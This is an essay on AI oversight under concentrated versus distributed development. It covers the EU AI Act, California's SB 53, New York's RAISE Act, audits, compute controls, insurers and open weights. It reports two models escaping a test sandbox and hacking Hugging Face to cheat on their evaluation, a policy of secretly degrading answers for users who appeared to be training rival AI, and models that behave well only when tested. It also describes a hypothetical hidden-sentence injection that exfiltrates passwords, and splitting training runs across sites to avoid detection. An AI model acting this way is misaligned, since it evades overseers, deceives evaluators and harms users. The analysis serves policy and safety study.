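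In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes adding a developer, a research commons with public and charitable funding and enough computing power to work at the frontier. One of Konwinski's examples of the risk from concentration is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make answers worse for users who appeared to be training competing AI, which Anthropic reversed after researchers criticized it. Konwinski concedes that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets, so it might be better at checking their claims than at competing with them.

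The leading American developers are still separate companies. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

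The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, requiring three racing labs to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The labs offset some of the benefit by racing faster. If they also share a common limit on speed, the chance falls to about 4 percent. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. Binding audits alone would still leave each company with the same reasons to hurry.

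## Who can detect a failure and intervene

Hanson thinks people already know how to control things more powerful than themselves. In 2017 he pointed out on Overcoming Bias that most firms, cities and nations are stronger and smarter than most individuals, yet they mostly stay under control, and none has destroyed the world. Outsiders control them through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving their actions in advance or knowing much about their motives. People can sue a company that harms them or stop dealing with it, others can shun it, and governments can turn against it. Its owners also have good reasons to be careful, because they lose their investment if they lose control of it.

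He added that if one small system quickly became more powerful than the rest of the world put together, these controls might not contain it, and safety would depend more on how its makers had initially designed it. Distributed development makes such a lead less likely, since other developers would have systems of similar strength.

Hanson also concedes that the usual controls have never kept one generation in charge of the next. Older people can use savings and contracts to retire comfortably, but they no longer run the world. He considers this problem very hard and not obviously worth solving, but it is most of what concerns people who worry about gradual disempowerment.

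The controls also depend on people seeing what is happening and having time to respond. A company's employees can refuse an order or call a journalist, and the company seldom does anything important within a few hours. An AI system can act much faster, perhaps without anyone noticing.

An incident in July 2026 tested the controls on a small scale. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on their own evaluation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

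### Staff and boards

A developer's own staff see the most, because they have the training records, the unreleased models and the models' full written reasoning. They can also stop a training run or switch off a public model within minutes. As AI does more of the research, though, fewer people will look at each decision.

Staff who notice a failure may not be able to act against their managers. A board has the legal power to overrule managers, but it gets most of its information from them and needs other people to carry out its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

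Employees can also warn outsiders. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them, and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects some whistleblowers. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who comes across a problem may have less protection.

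Employees can more easily quit in protest when there are several developers, because they can find similar work elsewhere. But if there were fifty developers, many would be too small to employ anyone mainly to look for failures.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can see only what the developer allows. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and had access to unreleased models, but Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the published version. An evaluator also can't stop a release, and can only publish its findings or say that the developer refused to let it publish them.

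No state law yet requires AI developers to give auditors access. California has created a class of approved auditors, but hiring one is voluntary, and the state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving them (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the developer can cite an audit it passed, which the court may consider but doesn't have to accept as proof of good conduct.

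Evaluators also find it harder to keep up as the number of developers grows. A team that takes eleven weeks over each review can finish fewer than five a year. If five developers each released a major model every two months, they would release thirty a year, and reviewing them all would take seven such teams. Twenty developers releasing at the same rate would require about twenty-six teams.

### Three laws for the largest developers

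The EU's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training compute to decide which models need the most attention. Compute is a rough measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the strictest rules can apply | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
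| Revenue above which they apply | No minimum | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |
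| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Under the AI Act, anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and have a copyright policy. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). After the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted by Cornelißen, 2026, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

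California's SB 53 leaves more to the companies. Large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state checks whether their claims are accurate. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later laws, and thinks California still needs stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models quickly and to pay for yearly outside audits.

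New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The act is similar to SB 53. Under the text printed by the New York State Assembly (2026), a large developer must publish its safety plan, follow it, and give a state office a summary of the risks from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months. These summaries matter for concentrated development because a developer far ahead of its rivals might keep its best model to itself. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

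The fines differ greatly in size. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a 3 percent fine is $1.5 billion, while a $1 million fine is ten or eleven minutes of revenue. New York's penalty works mainly by embarrassing the company, and perhaps through how a court might view it in another case.

California's law has already missed an important incident, the attack on Hugging Face, which state officials said fell below its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's definition of a critical incident helps explain how this can happen. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or destroy over $1 billion of property. A model deceiving its developer can count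 even if nobody gets hurt, but only if it shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. High thresholds limit how many reports officials receive, but they also exclude most of the early, fairly harmless failures that gradual progress is supposed to let people learn from.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer that never sold its best model might therefore avoid much of the law.

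European officials have also moved slowly so far. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to model developers on August 24, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). In early December, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, it was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could start that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The first case under a new law takes longer, and officials could presumably act faster in an emergency. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July,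 and New York's new office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

State rules may soon get stricter. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory audits, auditors who work inside the companies, and kill switches. New York's governor has also raised the possibility of a kill switch. California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)). But the federal government would oppose binding state rules, and the Justice Department has a task force that challenges state AI laws.

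### Which developers the laws would miss

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds, yet it tied with Grok 4, which took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, but New York's definition has no such exception.

More models will fall under the compute thresholds as training becomes more efficient. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor of roughly 3.4 each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations while staying under New York's threshold after about 16 months, and under the EU's after a little more than three years. The drop was much larger for weak models. When small developers are also counted, the compute needed to score 15 percent on their test fell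 almost 8,000-fold.

New York's law counts later fine-tuning toward total compute, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. But the law only treats someone as a frontier developer if they have used, or plan to use, enough compute to cross that threshold. A person who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with little compute doesn't qualify. The text doesn't mention distillation, so a company that trained a small model on a large model's answers might avoid the law while gaining much of the large model's capability.

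The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up that raises $5 billion, trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and sells nothing still has to report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a safety plan. The section on fines doesn't cover it either, because that section applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This is worryingly close to the classic scenario in which a small team gets far ahead in private.

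If capability came from a patchwork of agents, each agent's model could be below every threshold. So these laws suit the present, when a few rich developers do very large training runs. They would miss many developers in a distributed future, and would miss even the leading developer in a concentrated future if it needed little compute or had no customers.

### Chips and data centers

Controlling compute is one way to reach developers that a law might miss. AI software is easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that need power and cooling. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

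A chip maker knows how many chips it sold and to whom, but often loses track of them after that. A data center owner knows who is renting its chips, how many, and for how long. Neither can easily tell whether the customer's model is aligned, or sometimes even what the customer is training.

A data center owner can cut off a developer within minutes. Chip makers' refusal to fill new orders would take far longer to have an effect, because the developer would still have the chips it already owns. But data center owners have reasons not to act, because they earn a lot from developers and have signed long contracts with them. A government could order them to cut a developer off, and it would need to contact only a few companies because there are so few large owners.

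A fairly small number of smuggled chips could supply a large training run despite this kind of control. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need roughly 32,000 chips for three months. That is only half a percent of the 6.1 million chips that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The same number couldn't supply a whole frontier program, which also needs many experiments. Smugglers would also need a place to run the chips, and 32,000 of them use as much electricity as a small town.

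Greater efficiency weakens compute controls just as it weakens the laws. If efficiency improves 3.4-fold a year, the run that needed 32,000 chips would need about 2,700 two years later. Compute still explains most of the difference at the frontier, so controlling it can delay followers and limit who reaches a new capability first, but it can't keep that capability from everyone else for long. If Byrnes is right that one gaming chip could train a human-level system, compute controls wouldn't even delay followers or limit who gets there first.

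Developers could also spread a run over many sites so that no single data center looked suspicious, but the sites would have to keep combining what they had learned. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange would send 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites combine their results after every step, they will spend almost all their time waiting. Combining results only every 500 steps would add just 3 percent or so to the training time, though the model may learn a little less well.

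If a developer split a training run across ten sites with 3,200 chips each, the sites would look like ordinary data centers. An inspector searching for one huge building would miss them, and if a different company owned each site, none of the companies would see the whole run. But the developer would still need 32,000 chips, so sales records could reveal the run even if inspections didn't. Smuggled chips wouldn't appear in sales records, though an inspector might find them. A control system would therefore need both inspections and sales records, and someone with the authority to combine them.

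### Businesses, users, courts and insurers

A business that uses AI sees how it behaves in real work, which can expose faults that testers missed. The business can stop using the system immediately if it has another way to get the work done. New York's financial regulator has told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model can be a reason to update their risk assessments (Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*). A business can more credibly threaten to leave a developer when others sell comparable AI. If only one company does, its customers may tolerate faults that would otherwise make them leave.

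Individual users see only their own conversations, but there are many users, so a rare fault may show up in their reports first. A user can stop using a model immediately, but this has little effect unless many others do the same. Anyone can complain to the EU's AI Office about suspected violations, and New York will let members of the public report critical incidents. Users can't count on hearing about other people's reports, because New York exempts incident reports from public records requests and won't publish even anonymous totals until 2028.

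Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents and pay for harm it caused. In an emergency, they can issue an order within days to stop an activity, but a full case often takes years. New York's new law doesn't let private people sue over violations, although it leaves their other legal rights alone. Lawsuits work best when one company is to blame. If agents from four companies were involved in a mistake, the court first has to work out which of them caused it.

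Insurers could do some of a regulator's work, since they can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. They rely on applications and past claims, and usually review each policy once a year. They have trouble covering failures that happen together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the companies use one model with the same flaw, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but will owe $1 billion about once a century. Few insurers would cover that risk at a price customers would accept. Having more developers therefore makes AI easier to insure, provided that their models don't fail in the same ways.

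### Models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer recall it. If the EU ordered the developer to withdraw the model, the developer could take down its own copy and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but copies that users had already downloaded would keep working. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards.

Controlling compute doesn't help much once the model exists, because running it takes far less hardware than training it. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one able to run on a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models that summer and decided against it.

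Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders study it without asking permission. They can read everything it writes while reasoning, look at what happens inside it, and train it further to see how its behavior changes. If a safety lab suspects that the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, the lab can give it the same task thousands of times, with and without hints of a test, and compare the results. This would be harder with a closed model, since outsiders often see only a summary of its reasoning, and the developer can change the model or cut off their access before they finish.

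The lab could publish what it found, and the developer could train the next version differently, but neither could change the copies that people already had. Open models are also usually a few months behind the best closed ones, so researchers may discover a problem in an open model after the leading developers have built a more capable model with the same problem.

A developer could get some of the benefit of open release without losing control of the weights by letting selected researchers work with them on its own computers. However, the developer would choose who had access and could withdraw it. For models that can do only limited damage, open release seems worth the risk because it lets many people check the developer's claims. It is harder to defend once a model could help someone kill millions of people, since one person with a copy and the intent to do so would be enough.

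### The interveners compared

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | How fast | Effect of more distributed development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and board | Almost everything at their own company | Training and service | Minutes, if managers agree | Easier to quit and speak out, but small developers may have no safety staff |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer allows, or all of an open model's weights | Nothing directly | Weeks | More to check than they have time for |
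| Governments | Required reports, plus what they demand or inspect | Sales, and in the EU a model's availability | Months so far | More developers fall below the thresholds |
| Chip makers | Sales | Future supply | Months | Still useful while training needs many chips |
| Data center owners | Who rents chips, and how many | A customer's training and service | Minutes, if willing or under orders | Each sees a smaller part |
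| Businesses that use AI | Results in their own work | Their own use | Minutes to weeks | Easier to switch to another developer |
| Users | Their own conversations | Their own use | At once | More choice, but their reports go to more places |
| Courts | Documents they order companies to produce | Specific conduct | Days in an emergency, otherwise years | Harder to decide who is responsible |
| Insurers | Applications and past claims | Coverage | About a year | Losses are easier to spread, if failures differ |

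The people who can intervene within minutes mostly work for the developer or earn money from it. More independent parties generally see less and take longer to act. A single leading developer can therefore shut down its own system easily, but its rivals, customers and government may have little power to make it do so.

### The first week after someone finds a flaw

Suppose a security researcher discovers that a certain sentence makes a leading model send its user's passwords to the author of a web page when the sentence is hidden in that page. As far as anyone knows, nobody has exploited the flaw yet.

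If one company runs the model, the researcher tells that company. Its engineers can block the sentence the same afternoon and spend the rest of the week correcting the model, and every user gets the fix without doing anything. If the managers want to keep the flaw quiet, the researcher can go to the press, and customers can stop using the model. Regulators may not hear about the flaw that week, because one that hasn't hurt anyone probably isn't a critical incident under New York's law. Cloud suppliers could shut the model down but probably wouldn't. If no other company sells anything as good, hospitals and banks that depend on the model may accept the risk and keep using it, so the company has less reason to hurry.

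Now suppose the developer has licensed the model to four other companies, so five companies run it on their own servers. The developer can write the fix, but each company has to install it. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of installing it by Friday, the chance that all five do is 59 percent. Customers of a slow company can move to a faster one within days, which puts some pressure on slow companies to install the fix. If the five companies had developed their own models, each would first have to find out whether its model had the flaw too. Some models might not, and customers could switch to those.

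If anyone can download the model, outsiders can confirm a flaw and may publish a filter for it within a day, without the developer's help. But criminals can use the published details to attack people who haven't installed the filter. If 10,000 organizations run their own copies and 90 percent of them fix the problem within a week, 1,000 copies are still vulnerable, and nobody has a complete list of who owns them.

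Those owners would at least want the fix, because their own passwords are at risk. If the model would instead help anyone make a biological weapon, the people most likely to misuse it would keep the old version on purpose. One company could remove that ability from the model on its servers in a day, and five companies could do it in perhaps a week. With a downloadable model, the developer and the government could only try to find the people who had kept a copy, or prepare defenses against the weapons they might make with it.
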